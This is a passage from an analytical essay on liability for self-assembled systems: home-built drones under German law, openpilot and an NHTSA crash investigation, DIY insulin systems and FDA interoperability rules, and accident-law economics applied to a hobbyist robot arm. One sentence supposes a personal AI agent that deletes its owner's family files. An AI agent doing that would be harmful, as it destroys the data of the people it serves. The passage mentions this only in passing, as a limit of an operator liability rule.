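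The exemption covers building a drone but not flying it. Pilot Institute's *Remote ID Rules for Home-Built FPV Drones* explains that the owner of a home-built drone must build in remote identification, attach a separate module that provides it, or fly only in an area that the FAA has recognised for flights without it. The module's producer must attest to the FAA that the module meets the requirements. An amateur can therefore comply by attaching such a module, without certifying the whole drone. The EU also regulates these add-ons as separate products.

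Under an operator rule, the person flying a drone has to pay for the injuries it causes. Remote identification helps the injured person find out who that is, though it does not prevent crashes.

### The liability of the aircraft holder in Germany

Section 33 of Germany's aviation act, the *Luftverkehrsgesetz*, makes an aircraft's holder liable if an accident during the aircraft's operation kills or injures someone or damages property. Drones count as aircraft, and the holder is, roughly, the person who keeps the aircraft and decides how to use it. The injured person does not have to prove that the holder was careless or that the drone had a defect.

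In Germany, a drone's holder is liable even for accidents caused by events outside anyone's control. German courts justify this strictness on the basis that people on the ground have no part in the flight, and the rule protects only people who are not involved in it. Switzerland has a similar rule, which applies whether or not the drone was flying itself.

The German act limits and supports the claim in several ways:

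- For aircraft under 500 kilograms, the holder owes at most 750,000 units of account per accident, roughly €900,000. These are a currency unit of the International Monetary Fund.
- Each injured person can receive at most €600,000, or a pension of €36,000 a year.
- The injured person's own fault reduces the payment.
- The injured person normally loses the claim by failing to report the accident to the holder within three months of learning of the damage and who is liable.
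- The holder must have liability insurance.

If one drone injures two people who each lose €600,000, their combined claim of €1.2 million exceeds the limit per accident, so each receives about €450,000. Section 42 preserves wider liability under other laws, so they can try to recover the rest through claims such as negligence against the pilot or product liability against the manufacturer.

Most EU countries require drone operators to have insurance, according to EASA. In Austria, the cover must be at least as high as the holder's maximum liability, and according to JUSLINE's copy of *§ 166 LFG Direktes Klagerecht*, an injured person can claim directly against the insurer. Personal liability insurance can include drone cover. For example, one version of the German insurer VHV's policy covers drones of up to five kilograms, for both strict and fault-based liability.

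Insurance only helps if the injured person can find the holder. German operators must register and put their registration number on the drone, although VHV notes an exception for drones under 250 grams without a camera or other recording sensors. The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026), a bill sent to the upper house in August, would create a separate group in the register for drones that can strike a person with more than 80 joules. A 200-gram racing drone at 30 metres a second carries 90 joules, so it would fall into that group. The bill would not change the holder's liability.

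*Wilder Westen nach der Rücknahme der KI-Haftungsrichtlinie?* (Meyer and Krumm, 2025) concludes that the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive leaves no gap in liability. It lists four recent failures of delivery drones, including a crash after a faulty altitude reading and an emergency landing that a drone started by itself in a residential area. The operator rule makes the conclusion convincing for drones, because a person whose roof a drone damages can claim from the holder without knowing which sensor or program failed. German law has no such rule for a robot arm in a living room, so the gap remains there.

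### Who gets sued over drones

There seem to be few product liability suits over drones, and hardly any public information on how they ended. The one that best shows how responsibility can divide between suppliers is a Florida suit over a drone show in Orlando in December 2024. A drone left its formation and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. According to DroneDJ's *Mother sues Orlando after holiday drone show injures child* (2025), his mother sued five defendants:

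| Defendant | Role | Main allegation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City of Orlando | Authorised the show | Did not check the operator's safety measures |
| Sky Elements | Flew the 500 drones | Had one pilot for all of them and poor emergency stops |
| UVify, US and South Korean companies | Made the drones | Sold drones without reliable geofencing, which keeps a drone inside a set area |
| SPH Engineering | Wrote the flight control software | Left out safeguards against a drone flying away |

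The mother has to prove negligence or a defect against each of them, and the hardware maker and the software developer can each argue that the other should have kept the drone inside its area. In Germany, she could probably have claimed up to €600,000 for the boy from Sky Elements, as the drone's holder, without proving either. No judgment or settlement seems to be public.

Another plaintiff sued after a drone allegedly hit her on a fourth-floor balcony during the 2023 Macy's fireworks in New York. DroneDJ lists the city, Macy's, event producers and unnamed drone operators among the defendants, but no drone manufacturer. In the remaining suit, a Colorado family sued the drone maker Parrot in 2017 over a Christmas Day injury from a toy drone, alleging that the drone lacked safer blades, blade guards and adequate software for shutting it off. National Law Review's *Family Sues Toy Drone Manufacturer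 for Christmas Day Injury* suggests the complaint might be too vague to survive, and there is no report of the outcome.

All three suits concern drones that a company built or flew, so they offer no guidance on whether a kit seller or the author of a flight program would be liable for harm caused by a home-built drone.

### ArduPilot and PX4

Many home-built drones run ArduPilot or PX4, open-source flight programs that volunteers and companies develop together. Both programs' licences disclaim warranties and liability, but those disclaimers do not bind a bystander whom the drone hits.

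The flight-control programs can prevent the motors from starting when a sensor check fails and can bring the drone back when it loses its radio link. But the operator sets the limits and can switch off many of the checks, and so makes the final decision. If someone disables a check and the drone then crashes, an injured person has a better claim against whoever disabled it than against the program's developers.

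ArduPilot's licence, the GNU General Public License, also requires companies that build the program into consumer products to give buyers the information they need to install their own altered version, unless the program is impossible to replace. The companies do not have to support altered versions. A drone maker that uses ArduPilot therefore cannot block altered versions to avoid claims over them. PX4's licence has no such condition.

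### The kit rule and the robot arm

Under a kit rule for robots, a company that sold the motors, plastic parts, control program and model as one package would have to meet the safety requirements for a finished arm. If the hobbyist downloaded the model from someone else, the arm would count as privately built, and nobody would have to meet those requirements. A hobbyist who buys a motor kit for the SO-101 arm and prints the plastic parts would also fall outside the rule.

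The kit rule, like the kit-car rules, decides who must test and certify the product, not who pays damages. It would still help the guest in Europe, because the Directive's presumption of a defect might require a kit seller that skipped the required tests to prove that its arm was safe. The guest could not use this presumption for a privately built arm that no requirement covered.

A robot kit rule could also borrow the flight limits. An untested arm could run at low force near people, or at full force with nobody in reach. The limit would need a different measure from the one used for drones, because the tip of a small arm, weighing 300 grams and moving at two metres a second, carries only 0.6 joules, far less than the lightest class of home-built drone can, yet it can still injure an eye. Enforcement would also be harder, because neighbours can see and report a drone over the street but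 not a robot arm inside a house. The EU's drone product rules do not cover drones meant only for indoor use.

### The operator rule and the robot arm

An operator rule would help the guest much more. The guest would need to show only that the arm caused the injury while the hobbyist was running it. The hobbyist would owe the €100,000 whether the cause was the faulty limiter, the model, the swapped motors or the late camera images. The guest would be paid even when each part met its own specification, which is the case the Directive and section 5 handle worst. If the guest had ignored a warning to keep back, the payment would be smaller.

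A guest hit by a robot arm in someone's home knows whose it is, unlike many people hit by a drone. A register of home robots would therefore be less useful for identifying the liable person than for checking that they had insurance. Adding home robots to ordinary personal liability policies, as some insurers do with small drones, would cover many hobbyists who never think about the risk.

The rule does not help the owner of a personal agent that deletes the family's files, because the owner is the operator and would be claiming against themselves. It could help outsiders, such as a friend whose shared folder the agent wipes, but only if the law counted lost data as damage.

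The rule also does not directly make any supplier improve its part. In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Strict Product Liability in the UK*, Leloudas and Bulut argue that the British version, which also makes the operator liable for damage on the ground, shifts the cost of product defects onto operators and undermines product safety. They add that the problem grows as drones fly themselves, because a larger share of accidents then comes from defects rather than pilots' mistakes. A robot arm that runs a downloaded model already moves without the hobbyist steering it, so the same concern applies.

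A supplier can still end up bearing the loss through recourse. Section 41 of the German act divides the loss between the holder and anyone else responsible, mainly according to who did most to cause it. After paying the guest, the hobbyist's insurer could pursue the kit maker over a faulty limiter. But it has to prove the kit maker's responsibility, and the evidence is no better than before. If an insurer has a 25 per cent chance of recovering €100,000 from the model vendor, and the experts and lawyers cost €30,000, suing will lose money on average.

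An insurer that sees the same model in twenty accidents has better odds, because it can spread the cost of one investigation over all of them. It could also charge more to insure arms that run that model. Hobbyists would then have a reason to choose a different model, but only if the insurer asks which one they use and they tell it when they switch.

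## Driver-assistance and insulin systems that users already assemble

Two groups of users have been connecting open-source programs to commercial hardware for about a decade. Some car owners install a device that runs openpilot, the driver-assistance program from the American company comma.ai. Some people with type 1 diabetes link an insulin pump to a glucose sensor through an app they build themselves. Either system can kill someone if it goes wrong, and both have been used long enough to provide some evidence about accidents.

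### How openpilot came to be sold in parts

In September 2016, George Hotz, comma.ai's founder, announced the comma one, a $999 device that would take over much of the steering and speed control in certain Hondas. The company argued that the device should be legal wherever Honda's own lane-keeping and cruise control were, because it only did the same job better.

The road safety agency NHTSA wrote to Hotz on 27 October, in a letter quoted in *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit* (Crowe, 2016). The agency thought it was not enough for the company to say that the driver remained responsible, because some drivers would probably use the device beyond its intended purpose. It "strongly" encouraged Hotz to delay sales until he could ensure that the device was safe. It did not ban the device, but it required the company to respond by 10 November or face fines of $21,000 a day.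 Hotz cancelled the product on 28 October and complained that the agency had never asked for a test drive.

About a month later comma.ai published the openpilot code under the MIT licence. The company had no finished device on sale, so anyone who wanted to use the code had to find their own hardware. It later began selling hardware again. Its current device, the comma four, costs $999, the same as the cancelled one. The device contains cameras and a computer, sticks to the windscreen and plugs into the car's electronic network. The buyer installs it and can run either openpilot or a version that someone else has modified.

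Kit-car companies did something similar when they left out the engine. NHTSA had questioned a finished product, and drivers ended up getting much the same functions in separate parts.

### "Not a product"

Jalopnik's *Aftermarket Self-Driving Systems Are A Menace To Your Safety* describes comma.ai's terms for the software, which call it "alpha quality software for research purposes only" and state in capitals that it is not a product. Users must also "indemnify and hold harmless" the company, including for its legal costs. Meta's licence contains a similar promise.

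When the code came out, most of the lawyers who spoke to IEEE Spectrum thought the risk lay with whoever used it. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, objected that a company that publishes such code should share responsibility with the user, though he accepted that this becomes "murkier" as other developers change the code.

Several of the opinions favouring comma.ai came with conditions that the company may no longer meet. Heather Meeker said that a firm selling a product which included the code could be liable. Kit Walsh, who defended the code as speech, thought that selling defective hardware for modifying cars might be unlawful. Lawrence Rosen saw a risk in encouraging unsafe use or failing to warn. In 2016 comma.ai gave away code, but it now sells a device whose main purpose is to run that code. A court could easily treat the two as one product, however the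 company's terms describe them.

Such terms do not bind injured outsiders, as Michael Overly said of the MIT licence. The indemnity is also worth little, because a driver who has caused a fatal crash is unlikely to be able to pay.

### The limits comma.ai keeps

Although its terms disclaim everything, comma.ai has built in several safeguards. Its *Safety* page sets two main requirements: the driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. At the strongest steering the system allows, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. A car in the middle of an American motorway lane has a little less than a metre to spare on each side, so an inattentive driver could have less than 0.9 seconds to react before the car starts to leave the lane.

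Separate safety code checks the program's commands before they reach the car and blocks those outside the limits. A camera watches the driver, and the system sounds an alert if the driver seems distracted. The company tests each release in simulation, on hardware and in cars. The company also says on its page that an alert driver is necessary but not sufficient for safe use.

The MIT licence lets anyone remove these safeguards, so comma.ai uses other means to protect them:

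- Developers of altered versions must not disable or weaken the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and braking.
- A developer who changes the safety code cannot use the openpilot name, even if the change is harmless.
- That developer must also keep the full set of safety tests and pass all of them, including new tests for the change.
- If a version breaks these rules, comma.ai bans its developer and its users from the company's servers.

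Withholding a name and a server account is useful, but the altered program still drives the car without them. A ban could also leave comma.ai with less information about the versions it trusts least, because it collects recordings of drives through its servers.

Under the European Directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective part whose addition it authorised. A company that ignores altered versions of its product has probably authorised none of them, but one that sets rules for them and lets compliant versions use its servers comes closer to consent. It would be unfortunate if a court read the Directive this way, because that would penalise the supplier that had tried to keep altered versions safe.

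### Five crashes and a federal investigation

NHTSA opened an investigation of comma.ai's devices and openpilot on 21 September 2026. It covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes in which cars ran into stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane, killing three people and injuring eleven (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The agency has confirmed that the comma system was on or engaged in several of the crashes, and its early review suggests that openpilot may not have detected the vehicles ahead or responded to them adequately.

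The safeguards described above do little to prevent this kind of failure, because limits on steering and braking stop the car from acting too suddenly, and here the cars apparently did too little. The driver is the only protection left, which is why the agency's interest in the company's advertising matters. NHTSA quotes comma.ai's promise of "hands free driving for the car you already have" and its statement that the software can drive for hours without intervention. In its fine print, the company tells drivers to be ready to take over at any moment. A court deciding how much safety people could expect from the device would probably consider both the advertising and the fine print.

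One of the fatal crashes happened in February 2026 in Ascension Parish, Louisiana. A 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police vehicle stopped on a highway with its warning lights on, killing two people in the Toyota's back seats. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, an altered version of openpilot, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026). In its crash report, the company also says that the device appeared to be running third-party software.

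The families could sue the driver, who was responsible for watching the road; the developers of FrogPilot, who published the version in use; comma.ai, which sold the device and wrote the original code; and Toyota, which made the car. If the original code already handled stopped vehicles badly, comma.ai would struggle to blame FrogPilot's changes. According to openpilot's website, the system performs less well with stationary vehicles. This statement helps comma.ai show that it warned users, but it also shows that the company knew of the problem.

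Toyota's role in such a case could be larger than it first appears. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) explains that openpilot controls both steering and speed in some cars, while in others it only keeps the car in its lane and the factory cruise control handles the braking. In the second type of car, the carmaker might be responsible for a failure to brake for a stopped vehicle. The article also warns that a device that was switched on was not necessarily steering. Investigators will therefore need to establish which program controlled the brakes in each crash.

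It is hard to tell from these figures whether openpilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. By the company's count, cars with its devices have covered about 415 million miles. Three deaths would be about 0.7 per 100 million miles, compared with a little over one for all American traffic. But NHTSA learned of the crashes from company reports, a consumer complaint and the police, and it may have missed others. People also use openpilot mostly on motorways, where deaths per mile are lower, and the company's total may include miles driven with the system off.

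Insurance claims would be better evidence, but no insurer seems to have published claims data for these cars. Jalopnik found only posts by users. Some reported that an insurer had refused a claim, and one reported that an insurer had refused to keep covering the driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, told Jalopnik that it had no plans to evaluate aftermarket systems that control the car. The trade association SEMA said that the industry had no guidelines for checking the safety of these systems.

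The investigation is a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a process that can end in a recall. NHTSA told Jalopnik that it can act on defects in aftermarket systems, and that their makers must recall equipment that poses an unreasonable safety risk. But a federal rule against disabling a car's safety equipment does not apply to individuals who alter their own cars. The agency could make comma.ai recall its devices, but it would be much harder to recall a version that volunteers maintain or a copy of the code that somebody runs on an old phone.

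No court seems to have decided whether comma.ai is liable for a crash. Crash victims are better placed to recover compensation than the guest hit by the robot arm, because car owners must normally carry insurance. But the compulsory minimum in most American states is far below the likely damages for a death, so a family with a serious claim has good reason to look for a company to sue.

### Insulin systems that patients build

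People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and must take it for life. Too much can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death within hours, while too little over a longer time can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. An automated system adjusts the dose every few minutes using a sensor under the skin, a pump, and an algorithm that predicts glucose levels.

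Patients and their relatives built automated insulin systems before companies sold them. Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and others developed Loop, an iPhone app that sends commands to an insulin pump through a small radio device, in 2015. Loop originally supported old Medtronic pumps that accepted unsecured radio commands, a security flaw that allowed the app to control them.

The developers publish code and instructions, and each user turns the code into a working app. Elezzabi (2025), in *Balancing continuity of care and liability concerns*, explains that the developers could not legally market a finished app without a regulator's approval. As with kit cars, the rules leave final assembly to the amateur. According to Oliver, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Open source automated insulin delivery*, a 2018 legal opinion for the German Diabetes Association similarly found that building a system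 for oneself is not a crime, but that anyone who builds one and passes it to another patient can be prosecuted and is liable under product liability law.

### Who would be liable in Britain

In the main British analysis, *#WeAreNotWaiting DIY artificial pancreas systems and challenges for the law*, Dickson, Bell and colleagues (2021) note that no court had dealt with such a case and work out what existing law would probably mean for each party.

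Pump makers are strictly liable for defective pumps, but can argue that patients are using them for a purpose they were not made for. The German opinion accepted that argument outright. Dickson and colleagues are less sure, because some makers knowingly leave their pumps' communications open, and a court might call such a pump defective. Warnings against unapproved use may be enough to protect the maker. In a negligence claim, the maker could also argue that a patient who went to such trouble to build the system had accepted the risk.

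**Software developers'** liability is harder to determine. Many people in different countries write, test and update the code, and one view is that only the producer of a finished product can be liable. It is unclear whether the finished product is the code with its instructions or the system running on the patient's body. If it is the running system, the patient is the producer. The developers could also cite their detailed instructions and warnings in their defense. Whether they owe users a duty of care is untested.

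Ordinary negligence law applies to clinicians. A doctor may discuss home-built systems if the patient understands the material risks, and may prescribe a pump or sensor if responsible colleagues would do the same. The main legal risk is giving wrong technical advice that a patient relies on. Withholding supplies from a patient who plans to build a system could also be negligent if it causes harm.

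The analysis also covers parents who build a system for their child, who has not accepted any risk. A court would ask whether using the system was in the child's best interests, and the parents would have to justify choosing an unapproved system over an approved one.

The new European Directive would change this only in part. Volunteers who publish the code outside any commercial activity are exempt, so an injured patient would have to find a defect in the pump or the sensor. The patient could better answer the argument that the use was unintended, because the Directive considers foreseeable use and pump makers have known about home-built systems for years.

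Uncertainty about liability has already affected at least one patient. A pharmacist in Alberta, citing liability, refused to fill an insulin prescription after the patient mentioned using a home-built system. The patient had to get a new prescription and nearly ran out of insulin. A few days later, the patient told the same pharmacist that they would not be using the system, and they no longer mention it to pharmacists. Elezzabi heard only the patient's account. If it is accurate, fear of liability deterred a pharmacist who had no influence over the system's design, and led the patient to withhold information that a pharmacist might need.

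### The Loop study and the CREATE trial

Insulin systems have better safety evidence than any other systems that users assemble. Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, followed 558 people aged 1 to 71 in the United States for six months after they started using Loop, which they set up themselves with the community's instructions. The share of time their glucose stayed in the target range of 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre rose from 67 to 73 per cent, an increase of about an hour and a half a day.

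Severe low-glucose events, in which a person is too impaired to treat themselves, also became rarer. Participants reported 247 in the three months before they joined, a rate of 181 per 100 person-years, and had 51 during the study, a rate of 18.7. The researchers attributed one of the 51 to Loop. Nobody had a confirmed case of ketoacidosis during the study.

The improvement in severe events is probably smaller than it looks. Participants recalled the earlier events, but during the study researchers prompted them every week and checked each report. Some may also have joined after an unusually bad few months and would have improved anyway. The rate during the study was higher than in trials of commercial systems, though some of those trials excluded people with recent severe events.

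The study had no control group, and its participants were not typical. Of those who gave their income, 70 per cent had a household income of at least $100,000, and about 85 per cent had a university degree or a parent with one. The researchers excluded 241 of the 799 people who enrolled, nearly all because they had supplied too little data. Those excluded may include people who gave up after a frightening first week. Some of the researchers worked for Tidepool, a non-profit that was developing its own version of Loop.

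The CREATE trial in New Zealand had the control group that was missing (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022, *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*). It randomly assigned 44 people to an open-source system and 53 to a pump and sensor that did not work together automatically. About half were children aged 7 to 15. After 24 weeks, the open-source group's time in range had risen from 61.2 to 71.2 per cent, while the control group's had fallen from 57.7 to 54.5. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or 3 hours and 21 minutes a day.

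Neither group had a severe low-glucose event or ketoacidosis. That is encouraging, but 44 people using a system for 24 weeks add up to only about 20 years of use. Even if the true rate were 15 severe events per 100 years of use, a trial of this size would have none about one time in twenty. CREATE tested only one combination, a modified version of the AndroidAPS app with a pre-production pump and a Dexcom sensor, so it is good evidence for the algorithm but weaker evidence for what happens when thousands of people choose and connect the parts themselves.

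Connections accounted for 27 per cent of the problems that Loop users reported, compared with 10 per cent for damaged or failed hardware. Connection problems led two people to leave the open-source group in CREATE. The best-known accident also began between two parts, the sensor and the dosing system, where an unapproved program turned the sensor's signal into glucose readings that were too high. The dosing system kept responding with more insulin, and the patient suffered an overdose. In 2019, after the overdose, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients against unapproved devices and algorithms, The Hospitalist reports.

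At about that time, Oliver and colleagues noted that accidents with home-built systems were not recorded in any organized way, although severe events had undoubtedly occurred. The studies are therefore almost the only source of accident rates.

### The FDA's rules for parts that work together

The FDA has since made it possible to approve the parts of an insulin system separately. It created a device class for sensors in 2018, and in 2019 it added one for pumps and one for controllers, the algorithms that decide the dose. Each maker has to show that its part will work safely with parts from other companies.

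| Part | Connections | Records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | Meet fixed accuracy limits, and send readings securely and without gaps that would stop other devices from working | No special requirement |
| Pump | Pair securely, confirm commands, and stay safe when the connection drops, for example by returning to a preset dose | All insulin delivered, commands and confirmations, faults, alarms, lost connections |
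| Controller | Stay safe when data are missing or out of range, and work only with sensors and pumps in the other two classes unless the FDA accepts an alternative | Commands and confirmations, faults, alarms, lost connections |

Among other accuracy requirements, a sensor's maker must show, with 95 per cent confidence, that more than 87 per cent of readings are within 20 per cent of a laboratory measurement. A controller's maker can then design for errors of that size without testing every sensor on sale. Pump and controller makers also need a procedure for sharing their technical specifications with other companies and checking that those companies have applied them correctly.

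All makers of medical devices in the United States must investigate complaints and report deaths and serious injuries. The maker of an interoperable controller, which connects to other companies' devices, must also have plans that settle which company handles complaints, accident reports and investigations. The records must be available to all the companies involved. A patient with an unexplained overdose does not need to work out which company to call first, and the companies can compare the dose the controller ordered with the dose the pump delivered.

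Tidepool took Loop through this process. It developed a version under the controls that apply to medical software and planned its application around data from the 558-person study. The FDA cleared the software in January 2023. The volunteers' algorithm now had a manufacturer, which has to answer complaints and can be sued. Tidepool still needed a pump company to build in the software, so patients could not get the cleared system until the first such pump went on sale in 2025.

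Many patients still prefer to build their own insulin systems. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) reports that only open-source systems currently let users stop announcing their meals, because no company has clearance for that. In the 12-week CLOSE-IT trial, people who stopped announcing meals spent 66 per cent of the time with their glucose in range, against 69 per cent for those who continued, a difference within the margin the researchers had set in advance. Some of these authors helped to develop the open-source systems, but the trial was randomised.

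Similar rules would help with the robot arm's late camera images. A standard for control programs could set the longest permitted delay, and a standard for models could require the model to stop the arm when images arrive later than that. If the arm hit a guest anyway, at least one part would have failed to meet its standard, and the records would probably show which. A standard for the model's judgement would be much harder to write. A laboratory can measure glucose and compare the result with the sensor's reading, but there is no agreed way to measure how safely a model moves an arm around people.

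### Safety without a clear defendant

The insulin studies show that people can assemble a dangerous system at home and use it fairly safely, although no one is clearly liable for the whole. Liability may not have been needed because the builders had a stronger motive to be careful, since a mistake could harm them or their child. Many of the developers also use the systems, so their own mistakes could harm them too.

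Running openpilot puts the driver at risk, along with the passengers and everyone else on the road. The two people who died in the back of the RAV4 were in the same position as the guest at the table. Good results from insulin users are therefore weak evidence of how carefully a hobbyist would set up an arm that is more likely to hurt somebody else.

Neither case shows what happens when no supplier is liable. Pump and sensor makers are liable for defects in their devices, and regulators checked most of those devices before sale. comma.ai sells hardware and faces recalls. It may have added safeguards because it feared lawsuits, because of the 2016 letter, or because its engineers drive with the system every day, and the record doesn't show which of these reasons mattered. Nobody has compared similar users under different liability rules.

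The lack of court judgments is not evidence that these systems are safe. Dickson and colleagues describe obstacles serious enough to discourage a patient with a good claim from suing, and a family might settle with comma.ai privately.

Having an identifiable company does make it easier to notice a pattern of accidents. NHTSA requires companies that supply driver-assistance systems to report certain crashes, and such reports helped it connect the five crashes it is now investigating. The volunteers who write insulin apps have no such duty, so several overdoses with the same cause could look like unrelated accidents.

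## Which allocation gives suppliers the strongest reason to be careful

Unlike the volunteers who write insulin apps, a company that publishes a model for robot arms is rarely at risk from its own mistakes. The law tries to give it a reason to be careful by making it pay for accidents. Economists generally recommend putting the cost on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the accidents at the lowest cost. A company that expects to pay €500 for accidents that a €300 safeguard would prevent will add the safeguard.

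This test gives a clear answer when one party controls the risk. It is harder to apply to a self-assembled arm, because the supplier and the builder can each prevent some accidents, and each dollar of damages that one pays is a dollar the other does not. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the economics of accident law to AI, a party that could reduce the harm but bears none of the loss will tend to invest too little in preventing it.

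### Five rules for one robot arm

Suppose a robot arm has a 1 per cent chance, over its life, of injuring a guest, and the injury costs €100,000. A real desktop arm is probably much safer, but round numbers make the sums easier to follow. The expected loss is €1,000 per arm, and there are two ways to reduce it:

- For €300 per arm, the supplier can add a safeguard that lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which prevents €500 of expected loss.
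- For €100 worth of time, the builder can check the finished arm. This lowers the risk by 0.3 points and prevents €300 of expected loss.

Out of 1,000 arms, ten would injure someone if there were no safeguard or check. The safeguard would prevent five of those injuries, the check would prevent three others, and nothing would prevent the remaining two.

If neither party takes precautions, each arm costs society €1,000. With either precaution alone, the cost is €800. With both it is €600, of which €400 is the cost of the precautions and €200 is the remaining expected loss. A good rule would therefore get both parties to act. The builder's check prevents more harm per euro than the supplier's safeguard, so a court looking for a single cheapest cost avoider would pick the builder. But this builder can pay only €20,000, while the supplier can pay in full.

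If the builder alone is liable, an accident can cost the builder at most €20,000. The check lowers the builder's expected accident cost by 0.3 per cent of €20,000, or €60, but takes €100 worth of time, so the builder skips it. The builder would also pay at most €100 extra for an arm with the safeguard, so no supplier has a reason to offer the safeguard for €300. The total cost stays at €1,000.

If the supplier is strictly liable for everything, it adds the safeguard because spending €300 saves it €500. The builder owes nothing and skips the check. The total cost is €800.

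An equal split gives neither the supplier nor the builder enough reason to be careful. Each owes €50,000, so the safeguard saves the supplier only €250, less than it costs. The check still saves the builder only €60, because the builder cannot pay more than €20,000. The total cost is again €1,000.

Under another rule, the supplier is liable only if it omitted the safeguard, and the builder is liable for all other accidents. The supplier then adds the safeguard, because spending €300 on it avoids at least €500 in expected damages. The builder's calculation is unchanged, and the total cost is €800.

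Under the last rule, the supplier pays the guest and has recourse against the builder for accidents that the check would have prevented. This would work perfectly if the builder had €100,000, because the check would save the builder €300 and the total cost would fall to €600. If the builder has only €20,000 to lose, the check again saves the builder only €60, so the builder skips it. Recourse changes the builder's behaviour only if the builder has at least about €33,000.

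| Who is liable | Supplier adds the safeguard | Builder does the check | Total cost per arm | Average loss per arm left with injured guests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Builder alone | No | No | €1,000 | €800 |
| Supplier, strictly | Yes | No | €800 | €0 |
| Each for half | No | No | €1,000 | €300 |
| Supplier only for omitting the safeguard, builder for the rest | Yes | No | €800 | €400 |
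| Supplier, with recourse against the builder | Yes | No | €800 | €0 |

The result for the equal split assumes that each party owes only its own share, as in many American states. Under joint and several liability, the supplier would also have to cover the €30,000 that the builder cannot pay. It would then lose €80,000 per accident, and it would add the safeguard after all because doing so would save it €400.

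Three of the rules lead to the same total cost, but they give suppliers different incentives to take precautions that no court has thought of. Suppose the supplier could, for €50, make the arm refuse to run at full force until the builder has completed the check. A strictly liable supplier gains €300 from every builder who does the check, so it could pay the €50, take €100 off the price to compensate the builder for the time, and still gain €150. The total cost would fall to €650. A supplier that is liable only for omitting the safeguard has no reason to add this lock unless courts start to require it too.

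### When the supplier cannot pay either

The sums above assume that the supplier can pay for the harm it causes, but many kit sellers are small and volunteers may have almost nothing to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes this case. As with the uninsured makers of aircraft kits, people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to take care. They may also take up activities that are too risky to be worthwhile. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company can't lose more than its assets.

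Shavell also found that negligence works better than strict liability on people with limited assets, because taking care removes their liability altogether instead of only making them less likely to pay. Under strict liability, the safeguard saves a kit maker with €50,000 only 0.5 per cent of that sum, or €250, so it doesn't add one. If a court would make it pay for every accident whenever the safeguard is missing, adding the safeguard saves it 1 per cent, or €500, and it does. The same rule could even lead the builder in the example to do the check, since €100 of care would avoid €200 of expected liability.

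In practice, courts weaken this effect because they normally ask whether the missing precaution caused the particular accident. The kit maker would then owe damages only for accidents the safeguard would have prevented. It would leave the safeguard out, because doing so would again save it €250.

The problem gets worse when a company sells many arms, because the same assets have to cover all the accidents. Suppose a company with €200,000 sells 1,000 arms. Even with the safeguard, it should expect five injuries and €500,000 in claims. Since it will probably go bankrupt either way, the threat of damages gives it little reason to add the safeguard.

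*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a general version of the problem, in which people and companies that use AI agents check too little if they bear only a fraction of the harm. The smaller the fraction, the less they check. Their checking also adds to the tools and safety knowledge that others can use. For example, a hobbyist who reports a confusing step in the motor-numbering procedure makes every later arm a little safer, but gets nothing for it.

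### Making the supplier pay what the builder cannot

One remedy Shavell discusses is to extend liability to someone else who has money and some control over the person causing the risk. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) asked when that should be the manufacturer, in cases like a lawnmower that throws a stone into a neighbour's eye.

If customers can pay for the harm they cause, Hay and Spier found that the customers alone should be liable. They will then be careful and pay extra for safe products, so manufacturers will make safe products. If customers cannot pay in full, the best strict liability rule makes them pay as much as they can and the manufacturer pay the rest. In the robot arm example, the builder would owe €20,000 and the supplier €80,000, so the supplier would save €400 by adding the safeguard. The builder would still skip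 a €100 check but would do a €50 check, which a builder with no liability would skip.

This rule can backfire when customers differ in how much harm they cause. In one of their examples, a product costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine out of a hundred customers cause no harm and value it at $12.99. The remaining one causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. If manufacturers have to cover the harm, which averages $3 per customer, the price rises to $13 and the harmless customers stop buying. The price then rises to $310 because only the harmful customer is left. If manufacturers are not liable, everyone buys at $10, and society is better off by about $296 for every hundred customers.

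Something similar could happen with robot arms. In the worked example, the supplier would have to add €700 to the price of every arm, €300 for the safeguard and €400 for expected damages. A hobbyist who runs the arm in a locked workshop would pay as much as one who has it serve drinks at parties. Careful hobbyists might be the first to stop buying, unless the supplier could charge them less, for instance by selling a version that runs only at low force.

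Hay and Spier assume that buyers can see how safe a product is. Most people who download a model cannot, so even a buyer with plenty of money may not choose the safer one. This strengthens the case for making suppliers liable. Hay and Spier also leave out the cost of lawsuits, which weakens that case, particularly for small injuries.

Their model has a single manufacturer, and they say they do not know where responsibility should end when a harmful activity involves several products. Guns need ammunition, for example, and the man who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City used fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented truck. Where responsibility should end is the main question for a self-assembled system. If three suppliers shared the €80,000 shortfall equally, the supplier able to add the safeguard would save only about €133 by adding it, and would leave it out. Liability for the shortfall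 gives a strong incentive only if most of it falls on the supplier that can reduce the risk.

### Safety standards for only part of the supply chain

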